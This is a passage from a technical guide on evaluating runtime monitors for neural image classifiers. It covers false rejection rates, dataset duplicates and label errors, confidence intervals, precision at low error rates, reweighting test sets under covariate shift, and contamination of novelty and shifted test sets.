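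When the 5,000 in-distribution images are added to the novelty set, the monitor that rejects everything also rejects all 4,650 correct predictions, so its specificity and g-mean are 0. Its F1 falls only to 0.70, because its recall is still 1 and its precision equals the share of errors in the set, 53.5%. F1 can therefore fail to reveal over-rejection even when the set includes in-distribution images. Dang and colleagues at first chose thresholds by maximising F1, and in 116 of 864 experiments this produced a monitor that rejected the whole evaluation set.

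In the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, one monitor caught every CIFAR10 image with artificial snow but also rejected every ordinary image. Adding a monitor lowered the system's score on in-distribution data, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score fell from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64 for traffic signs, and from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64 for CIFAR10. Researchers test language models for over-rejection by sending them harmless requests.

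### Which images to use

If the dataset comes without a held-out test split, engineers have to set one aside before they train anything, because images used at any stage of building the system can no longer test it fairly.

A network classifies its training images much more accurately than new ones. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet misclassified only 0.25% of its CIFAR10 training images, whereas Dang and colleagues measured an 8% error rate for a ResNet on the test split. Networks also tend to be more confident on training images, so a monitor that uses MSP would reject fewer of them.

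Fitting the monitor has a similar effect. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images, so those features always fall inside the boxes. The monitor's false rejection rate on training images is therefore zero, regardless of its rate on new images.

Setting the threshold is the last step in fitting a monitor. If an engineer sets it so that the monitor rejects 5% of the correct predictions in some set, the rate measured on that same set will be 5%. The rate on new data can be much higher, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found in *RESCUE*. They tested monitors for neural networks that control simulated robots, where a false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded. They chose thresholds that gave a false alarm rate of 5% on validation data. On new runs of familiar tasks, one monitor had rates of 7.25% and 7.04% with two different robot controllers.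 Another monitor averaged 26.5% on tasks that were missing from its training data. The monitors also worked differently, so the unfamiliar tasks may not explain the whole gap.

Images that look very similar should stay on the same side of a split. Dario and colleagues split their landing images by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation, because views of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak information. Their test images came from 79 other runways. For other datasets, the unit to split by might be a patient, a street or a video.

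### Duplicates and wrong labels

Grouping by source is impossible when nobody recorded where the images came from, as often happens with photographs from the web. Copies can then end up in both the training and the test data. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such copies in CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They trained a small network on the training images and used one of its last layers to turn every image into a list of numbers. For each test image, they found the training image with the closest numbers. One person then inspected the pairs, closest first, and stopped after judging 20 in a row to be different images. Many copies differed in colour, position or scale, and CIFAR10 contained no exact duplicates, so comparing pixels would not have been enough.

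The search found 286 duplicates between the CIFAR10 test and training images and 891 in CIFAR100. Another team had estimated the share in CIFAR10 at 8%, more than twice as high, so distinguishing "very similar" images from "different" ones is partly a matter of judgement. A ResNet made no errors on the CIFAR10 test images that had duplicates in the training data, while its error rate on the full test split was 5.3%.

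A monitor will probably accept most of these images too, which makes its false rejection rate look too low. The effect is modest. If a monitor accepts all the duplicates and has a measured rate of 5%, its rate on the remaining correct predictions would be about 5.2% for CIFAR10 and 5.7% for CIFAR100. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source and published the result as ciFAIR, so anyone testing on CIFAR can use it instead of searching for duplicates. They also found 39 duplicates within the CIFAR10 test split. If one copy lands in the tuning half and the other in the evaluation half, the two halves are no longer separate.

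Wrong labels are harder to find. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated the class probabilities for each image using a classifier that had not been trained on that image's label. They used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many images, choosing those where another class's probability exceeded the labelled class's by the most. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged image, and the team counted its label as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

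Of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images, the method flagged 275, and the workers confirmed 54 as errors, or 0.54% of the test set. The confirmed share was much higher in CIFAR100 (5.85%) and ImageNet's validation images (5.83%). These are minimum figures, since nobody checked the images the method did not flag.

In the running example, 0.54% of 5,000 images is 27. If $f$ correctly recognises what all 27 show, the evaluation counts 27 correct predictions among the 350 errors. This hardly changes the false rejection rate, which comes from the other 4,650 predictions, but it lowers the measured recall. A perfect monitor would accept the 27 predictions, so its measured recall on the in-distribution half would be 323/350, or 92%.

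Engineers should not delete every flagged image, because many are labelled correctly. The workers found that 221 of the 275 flagged CIFAR10 labels were correct. In other datasets, the method flagged a correctly labelled photograph of an airplane taken from inside its cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. A monitor is likely to reject unusual images like these, so deleting them would hide over-rejection. Half the CIFAR10 test split would contain about 110 of the wrongly flagged images. In the extreme case where $f$ is right on all of them and the monitor rejects them all, deleting them would lower a measured false rejection rate of 5% to 2.7%.

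Newer tools still rely on people for the final decision. *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio* (2025) uses one method to rank suspected duplicates, wrong labels and off-topic recordings for a human reviewer. *CleanPatrick* (2025) provides a test for such rankings on images of skin conditions. Its measures include how many real problems a reviewer would find in the first 100, 500 or 1,000 images.

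The reviewers should finish this work before anyone runs the monitor on the images, because a reviewer who knows which images it rejected may be too ready to call them faulty. The engineers can then divide the cleaned images at random into a tuning half and an evaluation half, save the list of files in each, and leave the evaluation half alone until they have chosen the threshold. If they change the monitor after seeing the evaluation result, they need fresh images for the next measurement.

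### Rare but valid images

A random test split contains rare conditions only as often as the dataset does. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 evaluation images show night scenes, and $f$ is right on 46 of them. A monitor that rejects 18 of those 46 correct predictions would be a serious nuisance at night, but those rejections add less than 0.4 percentage points to the overall false rejection rate.

The design of some monitors makes over-rejection likely. For example, the darkest valid images are among the first to be rejected by a brightness check like the one in Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor.

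Test builders can collect extra images for each rare condition in the system's specified operating conditions and report the false rejection rate for each one separately. If they also want an overall rate, they should weight each condition by its frequency in normal use. Night images, for example, count as in-distribution data only if the training data for $f$ also contain night scenes. Otherwise, they belong in a shifted threat set.

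### Does the monitor catch ordinary errors?

The evaluation half also contains 350 wrong predictions, which engineers can use to measure whether the monitor catches errors on in-distribution inputs. These errors may be harder to catch than errors on a threat set. If $f$ misclassifies an ordinary cat as a dog, the image may closely resemble the training data, so a monitor that measures distance from those data is unlikely to reject the prediction.

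A single recall figure for the combined set can hide this. Suppose a monitor catches 4,570 of the 5,000 errors on novel images but only 140 of the 350 errors on in-distribution images. Its combined recall is 4,710/5,350, or 88%, although its in-distribution recall is just 40%. In-distribution recall therefore needs to appear separately, next to the false rejection rate. If the monitor rejects 5% of correct predictions, a recall of 40% is still far better than random rejection.

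### How precise is a measured rejection rate?

If a monitor rejects a share $\hat p$ of $n$ correct predictions, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true false rejection rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 5% on 4,650 correct predictions, the margin is 0.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4.4% to 5.6%. With 500 correct predictions, the margin would be 1.9 points. By the same formula, a rate of 5% requires about 1,800 correct predictions for a margin of one point and about 7,300 for half a point.

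The same formula applies to recall, with the number of errors as $n$. For the monitor that caught 140 of the 350 ordinary errors, the margin is about 5 points. A test split large enough to measure false rejections precisely may thus give only a rough idea of how well the monitor catches ordinary errors. The 18 rejections among 46 night images are rougher still, with an interval from about 26% to 54%. (For samples this small, a variant called the Wilson interval is more reliable, and these figures use it.)

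The first formula breaks down completely when the monitor makes no false rejections, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no false rejections in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero false rejections in 300 cases therefore only shows that the rate is probably below about 1%. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor for a driving system raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, and the paper gives 3.6% as the highest plausible rate. The formula above gives 3.0%, and the paper's higher figure matches a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% error at each end instead of 5% at one. The paper calls the result strong evidence of reliability, but a monitor that raises a false alarm in one of every 28 normal scenarios could still have produced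 it.

All these intervals assume that the images are independent. Test images often come in groups, and if a monitor wrongly rejects one view of a runway, it may well reject the next. With groups of $m$ images and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same group, $n$ images carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The runway test set has 2,212 images of 79 runways, or 28 per runway on average. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to the equivalent of about 600 images.

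Engineers rarely know $\rho$, but they can estimate an interval without it by resampling whole groups. They draw runways at random with replacement, recompute the rate, repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The choice of group can greatly change the interval's width. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues first resampled individual robot runs to get an interval for the extra cost of using one monitor. When they resampled the ten tasks instead, the interval became 2.3 times as wide.

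### Why precision drops when errors are rare

As the three invented evaluation sets showed, precision changes with the share of errors even when recall and the false rejection rate stay the same. Let $\pi$ be the share of predictions that are wrong, $r$ the recall and $\varphi$ the false rejection rate. The monitor correctly rejects a share $\pi r$ of all predictions and wrongly rejects a share $(1-\pi)\varphi$, so

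$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\varphi}.$$

For a monitor with a recall of 0.88 and a false rejection rate of 0.05, 10,000 predictions would give these results:

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,400 | 250 | 95% |
| 7% | 616 | 465 | 57% |
| 1% | 88 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

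An evaluation set with equal numbers of ordinary and threat images has an error rate near the top of this table, but the error rate of a system in use may be near the bottom. Most of the predictions the same monitor rejects would then be correct, and a driver who takes over after each rejection would soon learn to ignore the monitor.

Recall may also fall in operation. If nearly all errors there are ordinary ones, the monitor that catches 40% of them has a precision of only 7.5% at an error rate of 1%. Engineers should therefore estimate $\pi$ for the intended use and put the recall for that mix of errors into the formula, instead of quoting the precision from the evaluation set.

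Low precision can still be acceptable if errors are dangerous enough. Suppose again that a missed error is $c$ times as bad as a wrong rejection. Using the monitor is better than having none when

$$\varphi < c\, r\, \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With an error rate of 1%, a recall of 0.88 and a false rejection rate of 5%, the monitor is worth using only if $c$ is above 5.6. If both mistakes are equally bad, its false rejection rate would have to be below 0.9%.

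The robot simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show how strict such a limit can be. After an alarm, the robot stops, resets and starts the task again. The team assigned a penalty of 1 to each reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run. With one of the controllers, about 16 runs failed for every 100 that succeeded. A simple monitor, which raised an alarm when the robot's arm had barely moved for a while, caught 14 of the 16. Stopping those runs early reduced the penalty by about 0.09 each, or 1.25 in total. But each false alarm added about 1.24, because the robot had to reset and repeat a task that it would have completed. About one false alarm per 100 successful runs was therefore enough to cancel the benefit. The monitor raised seven, so by this measure it was worse than no monitor.

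Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would have done more harm than good if its false alarm rate exceeded about 3%. The limit is so low partly because failures in these simulations wasted only time, since all 262 failed runs ended by timing out. The team also chose the penalties instead of measuring them on real robots. If failures broke things, catching them would be worth more, and a higher false alarm rate would be acceptable.

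### When the test split no longer resembles operation

A false rejection rate measured on the test split predicts the rate in use only while the inputs remain similar to the test data. For example, a camera system tested mostly in summer may operate at dusk through the winter. Engineers could measure the new rate on fresh images, but they would need to store and label them, which is often impossible while a system is running.

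Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, proposed reshaping the old test set instead. During operation, the system only counts how often the value of each selected neuron in $f$ falls into each of a series of ranges, or bins, and keeps no images. Engineers can calculate how many bins they need in advance because the input limits and the network's weights determine the highest and lowest value each neuron could reach.

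They then make the same counts for the test set. If the share of images in some bin differs by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, they look for the smallest group of test images whose removal would bring every bin of every neuron within the tolerance. Let $b_x$ be 1 if they remove image $x$ and 0 if they keep it. With $q_{ij}$ for the share of operational inputs that put neuron $i$ in bin $j$, $n_{ij}$ for the number of test images that do so and $n$ for the size of the test set, the task is to

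$$\text{minimise } \sum_x b_x \quad \text{such that} \quad \left| q_{ij} - \frac{n_{ij} - \sum_{x \in (i,j)} b_x}{n - \sum_x b_x} \right| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i, j.$$

The inner sum covers the images that put neuron $i$ in bin $j$. Removing an image changes the counts for all neurons, and a removal that helps with one may hurt another. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a solver for mixed integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no choices under linear constraints. Multiplying by the denominator makes the constraints linear. Finally, the engineers recompute the safety figures on the remaining images.

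An invented example shows how this could change a false rejection rate. Suppose a test set has 4,000 daylight images and 1,000 dusk images, all correctly classified, and one neuron separates the two. The monitor rejects 3% of the daylight images and 12% of the dusk images, so its overall rate is 4.8%. In operation, half of the inputs fall into the neuron's dusk bin. With a tolerance of 0.01, the solver would remove 2,960 daylight images, and the rate on the remaining 2,040 images would be 7.4%.

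Cheng and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They built a test set in which the digits 7, 8 and 9 each made up about 20% of the images, and a set of 5,300 "operational" images in which these digits were much rarer. They used 20 neurons near the output and allowed the solver to remove up to 20,000 images. Each run usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop. In most experiments, reshaping the test set brought its mix of digits closer to that of the operational set, although the solver had no access to the operational labels.

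This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the team changed only how often each digit appeared, not how the digits looked. That is a much easier case than a new camera or bad weather. They also did not check whether accuracy or any safety figure measured on the reshaped set was closer to its true value in operation. Nobody has shown that the method predicts a monitor's false rejection rate.

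Removing images also can't add conditions that the test set lacks, such as fog. When a condition is missing, the constraints may have no solution, which would at least be a warning. An input that $f$ confuses with something familiar, like the dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues, is worse because the counts could match while the errors increase.

Weighting is a simpler alternative that keeps every image. In the invented case, each daylight image would count 0.625 times and each dusk image 2.5 times, which gives a false rejection rate of 7.5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this approach, called importance weighting, and notes its main assumption, that the relation between inputs and classes stays the same. The paper addresses a harder situation, in which the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time.

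*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) raises the related objection that a shift amplifies a model's biases, so estimates based only on the model's own outputs become less reliable just when engineers need them. The paper instead combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measures how well the original model agrees with the result. Reshaping by neuron values probably has the same weakness, since its information about the new inputs also comes only from $f$.

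A reshaped or weighted rate is therefore best used to decide when to collect new labels. If the rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, a labelled sample of operational data needs about 500 correct predictions to tell the two rates apart.

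## How is a set of unseen classes built?

A novelty set consists of images of things outside $f$'s classes. In their survey of safety monitoring, Ferreira and colleagues describe two ways to get these images. Test builders can use a second dataset whose classes do not overlap with those of $f$. Or they can withhold some classes of a single dataset, train $f$ on the rest and test the monitor on the withheld ones.

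Labelling is simpler here than for the other threats. Since $f$ is wrong about every novel image, OOD labels and error labels agree on the whole set, and assigning them doesn't require running $f$.

This only works if no image in the set shows a known class. Suppose a share $c$ of the images does, and $f$ classifies a share $a$ of those correctly. A perfect monitor accepts these correct predictions, so its measured recall on the set is

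$$1 - c\,a$$

instead of 1. A monitor that rejects everything still scores 1, so contamination favours over-rejection.

### Do the published pairings overlap?

Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR100, SVHN and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as novelty sets for CIFAR10, and used CIFAR10, SVHN and LSUN for CIFAR100. They state that known and novel classes never overlap in these pairings. Dang and colleagues later reused the pairings.

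Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) checked most of these pairs in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They first marked every class in the borrowed set that matched a known class, then searched the remaining classes for images that showed a known object. They also checked Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Known classes | Borrowed set | Borrowed images that show a known class |
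|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 0 of 10,000, judging by the class lists |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 0 of 26,032 |
| CIFAR10 | LSUN | 2 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 1,207 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 0 of 10,000, judging by the class lists |
| CIFAR100 | SVHN | 0 of 26,032 |
| CIFAR100 | LSUN | 2,429 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 2,502 of 10,000 |

CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 have no class in common. The closest names are "truck" in CIFAR10 and "pickup truck" in CIFAR100, but CIFAR10's documentation excludes pickups from both its "truck" and "automobile" classes. Some CIFAR100 images may still show objects from CIFAR10 classes, because CIFAR100 includes the classes "road" and "sea", and a photograph of a road may well show a car. SVHN contains only digits, so its classes don't overlap with those of either CIFAR dataset.

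LSUN is a good source of unseen classes for CIFAR10 but a bad one for CIFAR100, because its classes overlap with CIFAR100's. Its ten kinds of scene include bedrooms and bridges, and CIFAR100 has classes for beds, bridges, chairs and tables. As a result, almost a quarter of the supposedly novel images (2,429) show something that belongs to a CIFAR100 class. Dang and colleagues' networks were right on 73% of the CIFAR100 test images. If they did equally well on these 2,429 images, a perfect monitor would have a measured recall of only 82%, because it would accept correct predictions that the test counts as unsafe. CIFAR100 with LSUN accounts for 2 of the 18 novelty scenarios of Guérin and colleagues, so it probably had little effect on their medians.

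The traffic signs are more doubtful as unseen classes, because neighbouring countries share many signs. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues trained a classifier on 43 classes of German signs and used a Belgian dataset with 62 classes as novelty, to test whether monitors detect new classes that resemble the known ones. The German classes, listed by name in Johns's *GTSRB Visual Key* (2025), include slippery road, road narrows, and ice or snow, and all three are also among the Belgian signs on code-de-la-route.be. *TSCLIP* (2024) extracted 46 common categories, such as "stop" and "no overtaking", from the sign datasets of ten countries or regions, although not every region had all 46.

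Some of the Belgian images show known classes in a slightly different design, unless the dataset omits every sign that the two countries share. Those images belong in a set of shifted inputs. The benchmark counted every accepted Belgian sign as a missed danger, even if $f$ had read it correctly. Much of the set is probably still novel, since at least 19 of the 62 Belgian classes have no German counterpart if each German class matches at most one of them. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the 46 common categories leave out many region-specific signs, which a novelty set should keep.

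### Audits of novelty sets for ImageNet

With 1,000 known classes, overlap is much harder to avoid. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the novelty sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet classifiers. They ignored unclear cases and counted the images that showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes. These are some of their results:

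| Novelty set | How its builders chose the images | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 categories of scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Species absent from the larger ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes far from the known ones in a dictionary hierarchy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Classes close to the known ones in the same hierarchy | 41.6% |
| Textures | Objects with one of 47 surface patterns | 25.6% |
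| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that a network confidently assigned to a known class | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that human labellers judged to be novel | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay", and fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with ImageNet's "mushroom". The rest comes from individual images. Images of the pattern "striped" in Textures often show zebras, and a photograph of a table knife may also show a plate. Comparing class lists can find only overlapping classes, and it misses some of those. For example, in the dictionary hierarchy behind ImageNet, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet most of its images show German shepherds.

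These errors penalise better classifiers in particular. One supposedly novel photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the evaluation counted as a failure to detect a novel image, while a weaker network's low-confidence guess of "squirrel monkey" counted as a success.

Cleaning the sets changed the results considerably. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, then measured the share of Species images it accepted. Removing images that contained known objects lowered this share by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for a distance-based monitor. For one strong monitor, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained a known object.

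The low figure for OpenImage-O supports human checking. Guérin and colleagues' objection that this set leaves out borderline images still holds, but sets chosen by class name alone did much worse.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner set, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose each class after consulting dictionary definitions and biological classifications, and looked at every image themselves. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a classifier's top five predictions next to each image. They removed every image that showed any part of an object from a known class, and every image they were unsure about.

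People can also be wrong when they say an image contains no known class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 474 ImageNet images that expert annotators had earlier marked as belonging to no ImageNet class. They found a valid class in 197 (42%), confirmed 205 as novel, and could not settle the other 72.

Their own procedure was more demanding. Two annotators judged each image separately, using a description written by a language model, a reverse image search and examples of the most similar known classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept the image only if all three agreed. They also had to name the object. A monitor's test labels don't need that name, but an annotator who can identify a fish as a Denison barb has a good reason to say it is not an electric ray. The team examined 2,597 images, including a larger group that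 the earlier annotators had marked "uncertain", and kept 655.

### Withholding classes

Withheld images come from the same source as the training images, so they have the same resolution and general style. The method also works for text, where the withheld class can be a topic or a category of harm.

The main drawback of withholding classes is that it changes the classifier $f$. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) divides CIFAR100 into 40 known and 60 withheld classes. A classifier trained on those 40 has fewer classes to confuse than one trained on all 100, so the result is only indirect evidence about how the monitor will perform on the full classifier.

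Each new choice of withheld classes also requires another round of training, and the choice affects the monitor's measured performance. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, withheld four types of document in turn from a document classifier and trained five networks for each, 20 in total. One monitor's average AUROC ranged from 0.818 with scientific documents withheld to 0.911 with memos withheld, so testing only on memos would have overstated its performance.

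Balachandran did this after finding a mistake in an earlier test. He had used memos as the unseen class without removing them from the training data. The monitor scored inputs by their distance from what was normal in that data, so it treated memos as normal and reached an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. When he removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Replacing memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, gave 0.936 without any retraining.

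Error labels would have exposed the mistake at once, because a classifier trained on memos can predict "memo" and usually gets memos right. They would not expose a subtler version, in which engineers train $f$ without the withheld class but fit the monitor on the original data, which still includes that class. Engineers therefore need to check the file lists for both steps.

Balachandran proposes a warning sign for finding leaked classes in published tests without retraining. A simple classifier given the labels separates a leaked class from the others suspiciously easily, while every monitor fitted without those labels does badly on it. In a controlled trial, this check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. On 24 standard pairings it raised one alarm, for CIFAR100 with CIFAR10 as the novel data, which he attributes to the difficulty of that pair.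 These rates are provisional because the study is a preprint by a single independent researcher and its trial cases are not independent of each other.

### Near and far novelty

Near novelty resembles the known classes, while far novelty has little in common with them. Tamang and colleagues, for example, show a fox, which is near novelty, to a classifier of dogs and cats. *A Unified Benchmark* treats the 60 withheld CIFAR100 classes as near, and LSUN scenes, house numbers, textures and random noise as far. There is no agreed boundary between near and far, and one borrowed dataset can contain both. For a CIFAR10 classifier, the pickup trucks in CIFAR100 are near and the orchids are far.

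A monitor can do very well on a far set without responding to the class. Images from another dataset may differ in sharpness, compression or resizing method, and a monitor that picks up these traces will reject a new image that has them, whether it shows a known class or an unseen one. *A Unified Benchmark* concludes that published results on LSUN greatly overestimate how well detectors work.

Yang and colleagues tested three published detectors with CIFAR10 as the known data and Tiny-ImageNet as the novel data. At first, they counted every Tiny-ImageNet image as novel, even those showing CIFAR10 objects, such as six breeds of dog. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the in-distribution images, the detectors accepted at most 1.56% of the novel ones. They then moved the images with CIFAR10 objects to the in-distribution side, and the detectors accepted between 50.6% and 68.6% of the remaining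 novel images.

A detector that recognised only the source of an image would do about as badly. The in-distribution set now has 11,207 images. To accept 95% of them, the detector must accept all 10,000 CIFAR images and 647 of the 1,207 from Tiny-ImageNet, which is 54%. Since it cannot tell known classes from novel ones within Tiny-ImageNet, it would also accept about 54% of the novel images.

The relabelling may not explain the whole drop. A detector of this kind would still have an AUROC of about 0.95, but the three real ones had values between 0.888 and 0.904. The images in the two tests may also have differed, perhaps in how the researchers resized them.

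Fi-ImageNet-1k eliminates the difference in source because its 655 images come from ImageNet's own validation set. Rozumnyi and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, and every combination of classifier and detector they tried accepted at least 51% of the novel ones. State-of-the-art detectors built on trained classifiers accepted 3.8 times the share of novel images that they accepted on NINCO.

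This is close to a worst case because all 655 images had once passed a human check as members of a known class, so they are unusually easy to confuse with one. ImageNet's training images were collected through the same process and probably contain similar mistakes. If some of the training images labelled "electric ray" show barbs, $f$ has learned to label barbs as electric rays, and barbs are not truly an unseen class.

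Near sets also narrow the differences between monitors. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of the eleven methods they tested did not consistently improve on MSP. But a monitor that works on near novelty may still fail on far novelty. Bitterwolf and colleagues also created simple synthetic images, of the sort a broken camera might produce, and surprisingly many detectors did poorly on them, especially methods that did well on natural photographs.

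### What is unseen for a pretrained model?

Engineers now build many classifiers from a network that has already learned from a huge collection of images. They train only its last layer, or adjust the whole network slightly, for their own classes. DINOv3-7B, one of the networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, had first learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, which very probably included images of frogs and foxes, and perhaps of Denison barbs.

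The test labels stay the same, because novelty depends only on the classes that $f$ can output. But a good result then has a narrower meaning. The monitor may flag a barb as unusual because the network learned during pretraining what barbs look like, and it may do worse on a vehicle released after the pretraining data was collected.

Pretraining seems to help. With the best detector for each network, the classifier built on DINOv3-7B accepted 64.4% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images, compared with 80.2% for a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that larger pretraining datasets generally improve detection, particularly for methods based on hidden features, and that the type of pretraining matters a great deal. Neither comparison isolates the effect of exposure to the novel classes, and DINOv3-7B is also a far larger network that was trained in a different way.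 No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much a monitor's success depends on the novel classes having appeared in the pretraining data.

Withholding classes doesn't solve this problem either. In his controlled trial, Balachandran excluded CIFAR classes from the data used to fit the monitor, but his networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many breeds of dog. To keep dogs unseen, he would have had to repeat the pretraining without them, which isn't feasible for a network trained on a billion images.

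Engineers give models that compare images with text the names of the known classes. Some monitors add a long list of other names and reject an image that matches one of those better than any known class name. If the added list includes names from the novelty set, the monitor has information about classes that are supposed to be unseen. Test builders should therefore compare that list with the novelty classes too.

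A partial remedy is to collect some objects that the pretraining data could not have contained, such as products launched after its cut-off date or parts that exist only in the operator's factory. New photographs of old objects do not help, because the class itself must be new. Results on these objects should appear separately from results on familiar ones such as frogs.

### Checking a set before use

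The first step is to compare the class lists by meaning, looking for synonyms and for classes that contain other classes. Comparing only the strings would miss that a "bobwhite quail" is a kind of "quail".

Next, someone has to check the images for objects from known classes. If 5% of the images contain one, a random sample of 400 will estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points. If the reviewers find none in 300 images, the true share is probably below 1%. If they find more than a few, they should check the whole set, as was done for NINCO. It helps to show reviewers the classifier's best guesses and ask them to name the object, but they should not see whether the monitor rejected the prediction.

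Images of known objects are worth keeping in a separate group because they can show whether the monitor responds to style. If a monitor rejects 90% of the novel images from a borrowed source, but also 85% of the dogs and cats from that source that $f$ classified correctly, most of its apparent success is unrelated to new classes.

Test builders can reduce this problem by cropping, resizing and compressing images from both sources in the same way. They can then check for remaining differences by comparing simple statistics such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A stricter check is to train a small classifier to tell the sources apart, using only images of classes that both contain. If it succeeds, the monitor could be using the same differences.

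Finally, near and far novelty need separate results. If a set has 1,000 near and 4,000 far images, a monitor that catches 50% of the near ones and 98% of the far ones has a combined recall of 88%. If the proportions were reversed, its combined recall would be 60%.

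## How is a set of shifted inputs built?

A shifted set contains images of the known classes under unfamiliar conditions, so $f$ can be right or wrong about each image. In the notation of Tamang and colleagues, $P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X)$ but $P^{tr}(Y \mid X) = P^{te}(Y \mid X)$. Test builders either transform held-out images by computer or collect new images under other conditions.

Changing how often each class appears does not produce a shifted set in this sense. Cheng and colleagues did this with the MNIST digits and called it covariate shift, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, calls it label shift. The review's example of covariate shift is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

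### Transforming held-out images

Guérin and colleagues used three transformations from AugLy, an open-source library. They tripled the brightness of the images, blurred them with a radius of 2, and pixelated them with a ratio of 0.5, which roughly halves the resolution. Dang and colleagues used the same settings. ImageNet-C is a larger ready-made collection, with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C has similar noise, blur and weather effects for CIFAR-10.

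Transformations give test builders a lot of control because the altered image keeps the original's class and differs only in the chosen property. If $f$ classifies a photograph correctly both before and after the change, but the monitor rejects only the altered copy, the change must have caused the rejection. Collected images rarely come in pairs that allow this comparison.

But a transformation changes only what its formula covers. Darkening a photo of a daytime street doesn't add headlights, reflections or the motion blur of a long exposure. Real conditions also combine, as when rain falls at night on a dirty lens.

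Test builders also need to know how engineers trained $f$. Engineers train many classifiers partly on altered copies of the training images, a practice called data augmentation. If some of those copies were brightened, a similarly brightened test image is not a shifted input for that classifier.

### Collecting images under other conditions

Shifted images can also come from another camera, place or season. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) trained a classifier to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from an image bank in the Valencia region. Their shifted images came from two other sources, one of them Hannover Medical School. Because the machines, patients and procedures actually differed, the researchers didn't have to guess which differences to simulate.

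Images from a new source can differ in several ways at once, so if accuracy falls, the test builder cannot tell whether the machine or the patients caused it. The mix of classes may change too. The training data contained 2,443 positive and 2,501 negative cases, but the two shifted sources had 132 and 243 images, all positive. A classifier that labelled every X-ray from these sources "COVID-19" would have been 100% accurate. Such a set also cannot be used to test whether a monitor catches healthy patients whom $f$ misclassifies as infected. A collected set should therefore contain every class from every source.

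Class names also have to mean the same thing in both datasets. Yang and colleagues built shifted data for a CIFAR10 classifier from five ImageNet categories per class, with 200 test images per category. One of the dog categories is the African hunting dog, a wild species that may or may not belong in CIFAR10's "dog" class. Li and colleagues used STL-10 and CINIC-10 as shifted data for CIFAR10. STL-10 has monkeys instead of frogs, so its monkeys belong in a novelty set. CINIC-10 includes the CIFAR10 images, which are not shifted.

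### How strong should the shift be?

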